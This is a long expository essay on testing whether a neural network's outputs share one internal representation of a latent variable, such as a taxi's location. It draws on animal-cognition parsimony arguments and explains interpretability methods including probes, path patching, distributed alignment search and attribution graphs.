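# One internal representation, many readers: a test for world models in neural networks

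## The question and the background it needs

In neural network research, a world model is internal structure that tracks the state of some domain, such as a board game or a street map, and that the network uses to produce its behaviour there. Most researchers on the subject ask whether a network has such structure at all. A narrower question is whether several outputs that depend on the same fact about the domain all use one internal record of it, or whether each has its own.

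Suppose a neural network predicts a taxi's next move through Manhattan from a starting intersection, a destination and the turns so far, written as compass moves ("N NW NE E"). The input doesn't include the taxi's current intersection, though anyone with a map could work it out. At least three parts of the network's behaviour depend on that intersection, which determines which moves are legal, which of them lead towards the destination, and whether the ride should end. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined a real network of this kind and found a different mechanism for each: a signal that favours legal moves, one for the direction of the destination, and one for arrival. All three might use a single record of the taxi's location, or each might use its own. With separate records, the network could favour moves that are legal at one intersection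 while working out the direction to the destination from another.

The taxi's intersection is a *latent variable*, a fact about the situation that can be inferred from the input but is not given explicitly. A *representation* is the pattern of internal activity that carries the variable's value. We need to know what the inside of such a network looks like before we can ask how many representations there are and what uses them.

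### What a transformer does

The taxi network is a transformer, the same architecture as the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words in a language model, and intersections and moves in the taxi network. The taxi network first turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, and adds information about the token's place in the sequence.

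From then on every token position has a running vector of its own, the *residual stream*, which passes through a stack of layers (48 in the taxi network). The layers add to this vector and do not replace it. If x is the vector that enters a layer, the layer computes

x′ = x + (output of the attention heads at this position)

x″ = x′ + (output of the MLP for x′)

and hands x″ to the next layer.

*Attention heads* carry information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for every position up to that point. Each position's score is the dot product of its key with the query. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head adds the weighted sum of the value vectors to the current stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025)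 gives the example of the phrase "A scared, winged creature". A head whose query at "creature" matches the keys of adjectives copies "scared" and "winged" into that position, which makes "fly" a more likely next word than "debate".

The *MLP*, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. It projects the position's vector onto a larger set of units, called neurons, and applies a function that suppresses those with weak input. Each neuron that remains active then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by how active it is. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the latest position into *logits*, one raw score for every possible next token. Softmax turns these into probabilities, and a sampling step picks the next token.

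Because each layer adds to the stream, whatever an early layer puts there remains available to every later layer unless one of them adds its opposite. One representation of the taxi's position could therefore serve any number of later computations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, note that researchers often treat the stream as a shared resource, and that several layers may plausibly read a world model from it and write to it. But this availability isn't evidence that every later layer uses the representation. According to the work that Beckmann and Queloz survey, each attention head and MLP tends to interact with only a narrow part of the stream.

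Another property of the architecture makes duplication more likely. A head at layer 3 can draw on earlier positions only as they stand at layer 3. Suppose the network needs eighteen layers to work out where the taxi was after its tenth turn. A head at layer 5, working on the eleventh turn, cannot use that result, so the network may have to redo the work there. The architecture alone can therefore lead a transformer to hold several versions of one fact.

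### Features, probes and edits

The leading hypothesis for how a list of 1,600 numbers carries a fact such as "the taxi is at Broadway and 72nd Street" is that facts correspond to directions in the space of possible vectors. A *feature* is such a direction d, and the dot product x · d measures how strongly the vector x expresses it. Researchers also find features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. Each of those units is then a feature. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to descriptions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it.

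A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, and a network may need many more features than that. It can fit them in through *superposition*, where features overlap at angles smaller than 90 degrees. This causes interference, because a vector that points along one feature also has some component along its neighbours. In the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues put the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour at 48.1 degrees. At that angle, a vector that marks one intersection has a component along the neighbour of about two thirds of its length (the cosine of 48.1 degrees is 0.67). Networks can tolerate this interference when few features are active at once, because the nonlinear steps filter out the weaker signals. But it makes representations harder to count, since two features can respond together either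 because they carry the same fact or merely because they overlap.

Researchers usually look for a latent variable with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations to predict the variable. To find a taxi's intersection, they record the residual stream on thousands of rides, label each vector with the true intersection, and fit a linear map from vectors to intersections. If the map works on new rides, the activations contain information about the intersection.

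The maps must be simple so that the probe can't work out the state of the world by itself. Melanie Mitchell (2025) points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that a powerful enough probe could do this even if the activations held only a compressed list of past moves. A linear probe lacks that power.

Even a linear probe shows only that the information is present. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical network whose activations split into two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ contains a perfect model of the world, but the rest of the network takes its input only from Z₂. A probe trained on all the activations would recover the world model accurately, even though that model has no effect on the network's output.

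Something close to this happens in real networks. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task because it never varied. A probe still recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. In encoders whose word vectors started out random, tense probes reached only 60 to 63%. These were small networks from before transformers became standard, so the percentages are dated, but in any network, finding information with a probe does not show that the network uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction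 between available information and causal use well established.

To find out whether anything in a network uses a representation, researchers have to change it. An *edit* is a deliberate change to an activation while the network runs, made to see what happens downstream. Li and colleagues recount an early and very clean case from 2017, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero, and positive text when they fixed it at one. At least one later computation must therefore depend on the neuron, but the experiment doesn't show how many do, because the researchers scored only the tone of the output.

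### A world model or a bag of heuristics

Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943, before artificial intelligence was a field, that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out actions on it. Li and colleagues offer a modern definition that experimenters can test. They split the network into two stages, f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁ maps the input to internal activations Z and f₂ maps Z to the output. Z contains a world model M if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, maps Z onto M, and M is itself a simple or humanly intelligible summary of the world's state. They also require that no equally simple function can recover M from the raw input or from the output, which rules out trivial successes. The model is *causal* if M also determines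 some aspect of what the network does. For the taxi, M would be the current intersection, and it could determine which moves receive high scores.

The rival picture is a *bag of heuristics*, a collection of local rules that each cover a narrow set of inputs and share no common state. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe one in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which traces how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found neurons that each respond to a pattern in the numbers. One activates on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the answers in that range. Neurons that respond to other patterns also add a little to the right answer, until 158 has the highest logit, without any step that corresponds to carrying or borrowing a digit. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to get the sums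 right, and the researchers could sort 91% of the most important neurons into types of heuristic.

Testing the network from outside often can't tell the two pictures apart. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and calling that table a model of the game would add little. More common shortcuts also pass ordinary tests. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant and did well on photographs like those in its training set. It had learned, in part, that photographs with a ruler in them tend to show malignant lesions.

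Failure is an equally poor guide to whether a network has a world model. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained the taxi network and reconstructed a street map from its outputs. The map was tangled, and the network's routes got much worse when it was forced to take detours. They concluded that it was very far from having recovered the real map, and Quanta Magazine reported the result as a case of disconnected rules of thumb. Beckmann and colleagues then looked inside the network and found a faithful map, together with a faulty mechanism for locating the taxi on it. Even if some details of their account are wrong, the same errors could come from a network that lacks an accurate map or from one that has an accurate map but misjudges where the taxi is.

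Li and colleagues expect that many networks combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, and Beckmann and Queloz reach the same view from a wider survey of the evidence.

### Writers and readers

Much of the argument between the two pictures doesn't distinguish between two sets of computations. The *writers* of a representation are the computations that build it. Its *readers* are the later computations whose results change because of the value it carries.

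Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs, shows why they need separating. Mitchell describes how researchers found neurons that apply very local rules in a transformer that predicts legal Othello moves. One rule is roughly to mark B4, C4 and D4 as the other player's if a disc has just landed on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is sometimes wrong, but other rules correct it, and a large number of them together nearly always produce the right board. Mitchell takes this as a reason to doubt that the network has a compact, abstract model of the game, which seems fair as a claim about the writers.

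Even if several different rules put the state of square D4 into the residual stream, every later computation that depends on D4 might still read it from there, whichever rule supplied it. Similarly, a shop's till, returns desk and stock clerk may all update the stock figure by their own rough procedures, while the website and the purchasing department both use the resulting number. Conversely, a network might compute a taxi's position by one elegant method but store the answer in three separate places, each read by only one later computation.

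A network with a shared record can still be brittle, which is Mitchell's concern. If rough rules write the record, it will be wrong in situations those rules do not cover, and everything that reads it will go wrong together. This differs from the brittleness of a network whose outputs share no state.

The definition from Li and colleagues also leaves open whether different readers use the same representation, because it requires M to determine only one aspect of the output. Legality, direction and stopping are three aspects of the taxi network's output, and each could satisfy the definition with its own function g, applied to its own part of Z.

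## What counts as sharing, and what sharing would show

Psychologists argued that a theory is simpler if it explains many responses with one internal variable. Neal Miller gave the standard example, thirst in rats, in 1959. A rat drinks after hours without water, after a meal of dry food, or after an injection of salt solution. Its thirst can be measured by how fast it presses a bar for water, how much it drinks, and how much bitter quinine the water must contain before it stops drinking. A theory that connects each cause directly to each effect needs nine links, but it needs only six if every cause acts on a single variable, thirst, which drives every effect.

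With k inputs and m outputs, separate links number k × m and a single variable needs k + m. The saving is

km − (k + m) = (k − 1)(m − 1) − 1

The single variable needs 3 fewer links for Miller's rats and 80 fewer for ten inputs and ten outputs. With two inputs and two outputs, both theories need four links. With only one input or only one output, the single variable needs one more link.

Andrew Whiten applied this reasoning to animal minds in 1996. Researchers in that field disagree about whether chimpanzees represent what others see and know, or only learn rules about how others behave. A chimpanzee that registers "she has seen the food" could reach that state from many cues and use it to predict many actions. As Fitzpatrick explains in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy*, with such a state researchers don't have to credit the animal with a separate rule for each pair of cue and prediction.

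Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, denied that the single variable saves anything. In a later paper that Fitzpatrick quotes, they argue that an animal that reasons about minds must still recognise every behavioural cue, and must then infer a mental state as well. They are right about the input half of the diagram, where all k links from the cues remain. The whole saving is in the output half, where the m outputs no longer need k links each. In a network, likewise, sharing a representation can reduce the work done by the components that read it, but not by those that write it.

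### Whether economy is evidence

An economical theory may still be false. In *Black box inference* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed an empirical procedure for testing a model with an intervening variable against one without, and applied it to two psychology experiments. His later summary, *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018), explains that researchers who record only how often one response follows one stimulus can't tell whether anything lies between the two, but they may be able to if they record two responses to the same stimulus.

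Suppose a chimpanzee stealing food hides its reach in 60% of trials and keeps quiet in 60%. If the situation triggers each response independently, the two should occur together in 36% of trials (0.6 × 0.6). If both follow from one internal state that arises in 60% of trials, they could occur together in as many as 60%. The single state requires three links and the separate responses require two, so counting links favours separate responses even though the data might refute that theory.

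This kind of correlation shows that the responses have something in common, but not what it is. *Snipping or Editing?*, a commentary on Sober's proposal, points out that the mind-reading hypothesis and its behaviour-reading rival both contain intervening variables. Similarly, two answers from a network could go wrong together because both depend on the taxi's last turn, even if neither uses a record of the taxi's location.

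Sober does allow simplicity some weight of its own. In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* he uses the Akaike Information Criterion, a formula that estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log Pr(data | the model with its best-fitting parameters) − number of adjustable parameters

Sober applies it to experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee chooses whether to go for food near a dominant one. A model in which the chimpanzee forms one belief, about whether the dominant saw the food, needs two parameters. A model with separate beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and who was present needs six. The larger model fits at least as well, but to score better it must make the data more than about 55 times as probable as the smaller model does (e⁴ ≈ 55). Even a better score is only about prediction, and Sober notes that a model known to be false can sometimes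 be expected to predict better than a true one.

The formula also counts parameters, which are different from links, and the difference matters for the two-by-two tie. If each of two causes has its own link to each of two effects, the four strengths w₁₁, w₁₂, w₂₁ and w₂₂ can take any values. If both causes act through one variable, and the links are linear, each strength is a product aᵢbⱼ, so w₁₁w₂₂ must equal w₁₂w₂₁. The single variable saves no links in this case, but it makes a prediction that separate links do not: if salt raises the amount a rat drinks twice as much as dry food does, it must also raise the rate of bar-pressing twice as much.

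Economy might also help the learner itself. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) applies model selection to the chimpanzee's own mental model of behaviour, and argues that a mind-reading model would give the animal an adaptive advantage. A network that shares one record of the taxi's location could similarly learn the location once, with help from the training signal for every behaviour that uses it. But engineers fix the number of weights before training starts, so sharing doesn't reduce it, and any pressure towards compact solutions has to come from the training process. There is some sign of such pressure in "grokking", which Beckmann and Queloz describe. A network that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples abruptly starts to solve new ones, typically while measures of its internal complexity fall. This makes sharing more plausible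 in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular network shares a particular variable.

Psychologists have had to argue from economy and correlation partly because they can't set an animal's belief to a chosen value, which researchers can very nearly do with a neural network.

### Conditions for sharing

The definition from Li and colleagues gives a precise starting point. In their notation f₂ maps the internal activations Z to the output, and g reads the world model M out of Z. Let h pick out one aspect of the output, such as which moves the taxi network treats as legal. M is causal if some function ψ satisfies h ∘ f₂ = ψ ∘ g, which means that M alone determines that aspect. To turn this into a definition of sharing, take every aspect h₁, …, hₘ that should depend on the variable and require the same g for all of them:

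hᵢ ∘ f₂ = ψᵢ ∘ g for i = 1, …, m

(Direction also depends on the destination, so M must include the destination or the experimenter must keep it constant.)

These equations can hold on every ordinary ride without any sharing. Suppose the network keeps two copies of the taxi's location and uses one for legality and the other for direction. As long as the copies agree, a g that depends only on the first copy will predict both behaviours perfectly. The equations fail only for activations in which the copies disagree, and no ordinary ride produces those. Li and colleagues recommend checking causal claims on activations that real inputs don't produce, and any test for sharing needs this check.

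In practice, then, a researcher who claims that several readers share a representation needs to establish four things:

1. The readers take the value from the same site (a token position and layer) and from the same direction in the activation vector there.
2. Each reader makes causal use of the value, so that changing what this reader receives, and nothing else, changes its result.
3. A common edit, meaning one identical change under every question, produces the right change in every answer.
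4. No bypass carries the variable to the answers by another route.

In a transformer, "the same site" can span several layers, because the residual stream carries a vector forward through them. Readers at layers 20 and 30 can share a representation if both use what the same earlier layer wrote. If a layer in between has recomputed the value, they may be using two representations. Li and colleagues mention that an effective edit to a transformer may require changes at several layers. An experimenter who makes such changes should check whether they alter one representation or several.

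The word "right" in the condition on common edits excludes many cases. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when Templeton and colleagues set Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model kept steering conversations back to the bridge and claimed to be the bridge when asked about its physical form. The feature clearly affects the output in many contexts, but a single later computation that promotes talk of the bridge could produce much of this behavior, and the edit didn't give the model a different fact to reason from. A better test of sharing would replace the model's representation of the Golden Gate Bridge with its representation of the Brooklyn Bridge, then check whether the model gives New York as the city and 1883 as the opening year.

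A bypass shows up when an edit only partly works. If the edit moves the taxi to a new intersection, but the network still gives some weight to the moves that were legal at the old one, the old location is probably reaching the output by another path. Researchers can also run the test in reverse, changing the ride while holding the representation at its old value. Any answer that follows the new ride must depend on something other than that representation. Because an edit can shift one answer completely and another by half, the results will usually show a degree of sharing rather than a plain yes or no. Distinguishing a bypass from a full second copy takes further tests, which are covered in a separate section.

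### How to count readers

Fan-out is the number of distinct readers, so it depends on when two readers count as distinct. For example, a transformer that predicts Othello moves scores each of the 60 squares that start the game empty. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has. The owner of the disc on D4 therefore affects whether many moves are legal, and the scores for those moves could be counted as separate readers or as one computation repeated.

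Sixty is too many, because the disc on D4 can affect only moves on its own row, column or diagonals. These lines contain 27 other squares, and three of them (E4, D5 and E5) are never open to a move, so the disc can affect at most 24 moves. In any given position it will affect far fewer.

A person would state one rule and apply it to all 24 moves. A computer program could do the same with a loop, but a transformer has no built-in loop over the squares of a board. Each move's score has its own weights in the output matrix, and the neurons that detect a line of discs in one corner may have nothing in common with those for another corner. The network could therefore learn the rule well for one part of the board and badly for another. Two readers are mechanically distinct if a researcher can disable one and leave the other working. By this standard, the 24 scores might involve many readers or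 only a few, since one neuron that reads D4 and affects ten scores counts as a single reader.

One can also count by function, treating readers as distinct when they use the value to determine different things. All 24 scores then count as one use, because they all concern legality. A computation that estimates which player is ahead would be a second use.

The mechanical count matters more for finding out whether the network has one record of D4, because each separately learned reader might rely on its own copy. The functional count is more informative about how widely the network uses its record. For example, an estimate of who is ahead would be better evidence of wide use than a twenty-fifth legality score.

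Neither count should include every computation that could have read the value. Let d be the direction in the residual stream that carries the value, and w the input weights of some neuron. The neuron receives w · d times the strength of the representation, so it receives nothing if w is at right angles to d, however strong the representation is. But exact right angles are rare. The cosine between two random directions in the taxi network's 1,600 dimensions is typically around 0.025 in size (1/√1600), so nearly every neuron picks up a trace of nearly everything in the stream. Most of these traces make no difference, because the neuron stays inactive or the rest of the network doesn't respond to the small change. Counting from the weights alone would therefore include nearly every neuron as a reader of nearly everything, so researchers have to count by the effect on the result.

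### From many readers to a world model

Suppose a representation passes all these tests and has many readers. The argument from there to a world model has five premises:

1. The network holds the value of a latent variable in one representation, and this value is usually correct.
2. Several distinct readers use that representation, each to settle a different question.
3. In the domain itself, the answers to those questions all depend on that variable.
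4. A bag of heuristics has no common state that all its rules use.
5. Internal structure that tracks the state of a domain, and that the network uses to produce its behaviour there, is a world model.

It follows that the network doesn't handle this variable with a bag of heuristics alone, and that it has a world model of at least this part of the domain. But a network might use one shared record of the taxi's location and still choose routes with disconnected rules. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, expects something like this to be common. His "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" holds that deep learning systems often rely on many locally reliable fragments and reuse few principles across cases.

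The most obvious counterexamples to the link between fan-out and world models are features for the current token's identity and position. A great many computations in a language model depend on whether the current word is "bank" or on where it falls in the sequence. These features may have more readers than any others, yet they represent nothing beyond the text. The best reply is that a simple function can compute them directly from the input, so they aren't latent variables or, in the terms of Li and colleagues, a *learned* world model.

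That reply works for tokens and positions, but it is often harder to judge whether a network has learned a variable. Li and colleagues note that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of facts about the world, including geography. Other researchers have found linear representations of geography inside language models, but Li and colleagues say it would take more work to show that the models learned them in this sense. Wide fan-out can't show this, because a network can use a variable it received ready-made in as many ways as one it computed.

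A network also has to infer some variables that describe only the text, such as the language of a passage. If we treat the text as the domain, we can say that the network models it, but the argument then proves something weaker than what most people mean by a world model. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition. Its own framework relies on latent variables, so it also depends on which variables we allow.

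A second difficulty is that a system might model its domain without sharing anything. Suppose the taxi network keeps three copies of the location, one each for legality, direction and stopping, and all three are always right. The network satisfies the definition from Li and colleagues, and it would be odd to deny that it models the city just because it stores the location three times. A bank that keeps copies of its accounts in several data centres still has a record of what its customers own.

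The best reply is that it matters why the copies agree. A bank's copies agree because a procedure synchronises them, so a correction to one reaches the others. If a network had such a procedure, an edit to one copy would spread, and the copies would behave much like one shared record. If the copies agree only because three separate computations happen to be accurate, nothing keeps them in agreement on rides unlike those in training. Three such copies are a weaker basis for predicting how the network will behave in new situations, though they don't show that it has no world model.

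So the argument should claim only that fan-out is evidence for a world model, not that the two always go together. Sober relies on the law of likelihood, by which an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. A network is much more likely to use one inferred fact in many different ways if it models its domain than if it relies on a bag of heuristics. Separate copies of the fact are fairly probable either way, especially in a transformer, whose architecture can force it to work out the same fact more than once. Finding copies should therefore shift our opinion less than finding a shared record does.

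### Two other standards

One aspect of the output is enough to meet Li and colleagues' criteria, which they call relatively weak. They also define a much stronger condition, under which a world model is *causally complete* if it determines the entire output. They think this is possible for networks trained on small artificial tasks but unlikely for ChatGPT. Sharing falls between the two, since it requires several aspects of the output to depend on one variable. Li and colleagues also allow for *local* world models, which operate only in some situations, and suspect that general-purpose systems have no other kind. Sharing could likewise be local, so that a representation has many readers when the text describes a street map but none when it describes a recipe.

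The philosopher Stephen Stich set a more demanding standard in 1978, when he separated beliefs from what he called *subdoxastic* states, which help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. An example is the grammatical rules in whatever mechanism lets us understand speech. One difference is that we have conscious access to most of our beliefs, but this doesn't help us assess the taxi network. The other is that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new conclusions. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule of grammar holds, then Chomsky is badly mistaken. If you also believed that the rule held, you would conclude at once that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is only stored in your speech mechanism, you won't draw that conclusion, because the stored rule contributes to little besides understanding sentences.

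Subdoxastic states could easily satisfy Li and colleagues' definition. An early stage of vision that estimates distance tracks the world and affects behaviour, even if nothing outside the visual system can use the estimate. High fan-out brings a representation closer to a belief in Stich's sense, but even a representation with many readers may be limited to a fixed set of uses. The taxi network could use one record of location to work out which moves are legal, which direction to take and when to stop, yet be unable to use it for anything else. A belief can also be used to answer new questions, so testing for one requires a question that played no part in the network's training.

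## How to trace which computations read a representation

The simplest way to find out whether anything in a network reads a representation is *activation patching*. Suppose two rides have the same number of turns, but one takes the taxi to Broadway and 72nd Street and the other to Broadway and 79th. A researcher runs the taxi network on both rides and stores its activations, then reruns the first ride with the residual stream at one layer and token position replaced by the vector from the second. If the network now favours moves that are legal only at 79th Street, the vector contained the location, or at least something that legality depends on.

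The trouble is that every later component receives the changed vector, and some of them respond only because other components have responded. Activation patching therefore shows that the vector has readers without identifying them. *Path patching* does identify them, by changing only the signal that one component (the sender) passes to another (the receiver):

1. Run the network on the clean input and store what every component computes.
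2. Run it on an altered input, which differs in the fact of interest, and store what the sender computes.
3. Run the clean input again with the sender's altered output in place, while holding the other components between sender and receiver at their clean values. Record what the receiver now computes.
4. Run the clean input once more and replace only the receiver's result with the one from step 3. Everything after the receiver responds as usual.
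5. Compare the final output with that of the clean run.

Here is a small example. A feature has strength s = 3 on the clean input and s = 1 on the altered one. Three later components might read it:

A = 2s, B = s + 1, C = A/2 + 1, output = A + B + C

C depends on A but takes nothing from s directly.

| What the researcher changes | A | B | C | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean run) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 | |
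| s for all components (activation patching) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −8 |
| s as A receives it | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| s as B receives it | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 | −2 |
| s as C receives it | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 0 |

Activation patching changes all three components, so C looks like a reader. Path patching shows that only A and B read the feature, so its fan-out is two.

The separate effects add up to the total of 8 because everything in this example is linear, but real networks generally aren't. If the output depended only on the larger of two equal signals, lowering either one alone would not change it, and neither reader would appear to use the representation. It's therefore safer to check the receiver's own result at step 3 as well as the final output.

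In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their senders were attention heads, and they froze the other heads but let the MLPs recompute. A path they counted as direct can therefore pass through an MLP, and that MLP may be what reads the sender.

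Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They first rewrite the network so that every component that uses a signal has its own copy of it. A network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, computes

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

and they give each appearance of x its own label:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

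Changing x₃ alone alters what f₁ receives from f₀ but not what f₀ adds to the output directly. (These copies exist only in the researcher's bookkeeping, so they have no bearing on whether the network itself stores a fact once or several times.)

With the rewritten network, a researcher can also check whether a list of paths is complete by feeding altered inputs through every path that isn't on the list. If the list is complete, the output should stay the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on *induction heads*, which let a model that has already seen "Nathan" complete a later "N" with "athan". They scored each list on a scale where 100% means the output is unaffected and 0% means the list does no better than assuming the heads don't matter. In a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, the standard account of what these heads receive scored 28.2%, and adding some less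 obvious paths raised this to 48.6%. The standard account evidently leaves out a lot, even though induction heads are among the best-understood mechanisms and the network is tiny. They also stress that a result holds only for the kind of input tested. For example, a component that ignores the taxi's location on short rides might still use it on long ones.

### Testing many paths cheaply

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, which gives 9,504 pairs in which one head could send a signal to a later one. Running the whole procedure for each pair is slow. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects from gradients instead:

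effect ≈ (altered activation − clean activation) × (slope of the output with respect to that activation)

According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this takes two forward passes and one backward pass for an entire circuit. Syed and colleagues extended the method from components to the connections between them. In the example above, the slope of the output with respect to A's input s is 3, of which 2 comes through A directly and 1 through C. Since s changes by −2, the estimated effect is −6, which exactly matches the true effect.

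The estimate can be inaccurate when the slope changes between the two values. Suppose a neuron outputs s − 2 if this is positive and zero otherwise. When s falls from 3 to 1, its output falls from 1 to 0. But the slope at s = 3 is 1, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 2. Hanna and colleagues made such estimates more faithful by integrating the gradient, which in effect averages the slope between the two values. Here the slope is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5, which gives the correct fall of 1. Researchers can use gradient estimates to find likely readers, then confirm them with path patching.

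### Finding the part of a vector to exchange

Patching exchanges whole vectors or component outputs, which carry many facts at once. The vector from the second taxi ride could contain the location, the last turn and the destination. Geiger and colleagues developed *distributed alignment search* in 2023 to look for the part of a vector that carries one chosen variable.

The researcher starts with pairs of inputs, a base and a source, and works out what the network should answer if that variable alone came from the source. For the taxi, this could be the best move from the source ride's location towards the base ride's destination. Let z_b and z_s be the two activation vectors at some layer. The network then runs on the base input with

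z′ = z_b + P(z_s − z_b)

where P projects onto a small subspace. If the subspace were the first axis of a two-dimensional space, exchanging (1, 2) with (5, 7) would give (5, 2). The search adjusts the subspace by gradient descent until the exchange produces the chosen answer on as many training pairs as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

Unlike a probe, which finds directions that predict the location, this search finds directions that change behaviour as a new location should. But because the search optimises for the right answer, it may find a subspace that can push the output towards that answer but that the network doesn't normally use to carry the location. Testing the subspace on new pairs of rides is a partial safeguard. A better one is to fit it on one question, such as which moves are legal, and test it on another, such as when to stop, because the search didn't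 optimise for the second.

### How an attribution graph works

All these methods require a researcher to guess in advance which components or variables matter. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find candidates using *attribution graphs*. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others, and how much, while a model processed one prompt.

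Raw neurons make poor units for such a diagram because each tends to respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reproduces the output of an MLP from its input instead of rewriting a single vector. In their *cross-layer* transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the imitated MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

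a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The encoder E determines what a feature responds to, the decoders D determine what it writes at each layer, and JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active on each token.

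Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, which only roughly imitates the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best version agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only half of the test prompts, although the test prompts excluded easy cases where the original was very confident.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer and position. They also freeze the *attention patterns*, the weights that each head gives to earlier positions, and the factors that normalise the size of the residual stream at their values from the original run. The corrected model's output then matches the original model's exactly on this prompt, but the corrected model may compute it differently. Error nodes also have no inputs, so nobody can trace them further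 back.

Because the attention patterns are constant, each head now acts as a fixed linear map. The contribution of a source feature s to a target t is therefore a simple product, the source's activation times the weight that connects the two:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

The weight w covers every route from what s writes to what t reads, both directly through the residual stream and through attention heads. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the input of "Texas". If another feature contributes 1.5 and an error node contributes −0.5, the total input is 3, and "Texas" activates if its threshold is below 3.

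Even a short prompt can produce millions of these edges, so the next step is *pruning*. An algorithm adds up each node's influence on the output along all paths. It keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. Researchers then group nodes with similar roles into *supernodes* by hand. For instance, on a prompt about an acronym, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered for that prompt.

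### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals, and these combine with the "Texas" features to promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

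Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph in the real model by *inhibition*, which sets a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the features that promote capitals mostly unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

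For a more specific test, they replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and found the "California" features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Like swapping the Golden Gate Bridge for the Brooklyn Bridge, as suggested earlier, this is much better evidence than inhibition alone. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked but needed stronger activation, which suggests that those features fit the mechanism less naturally.

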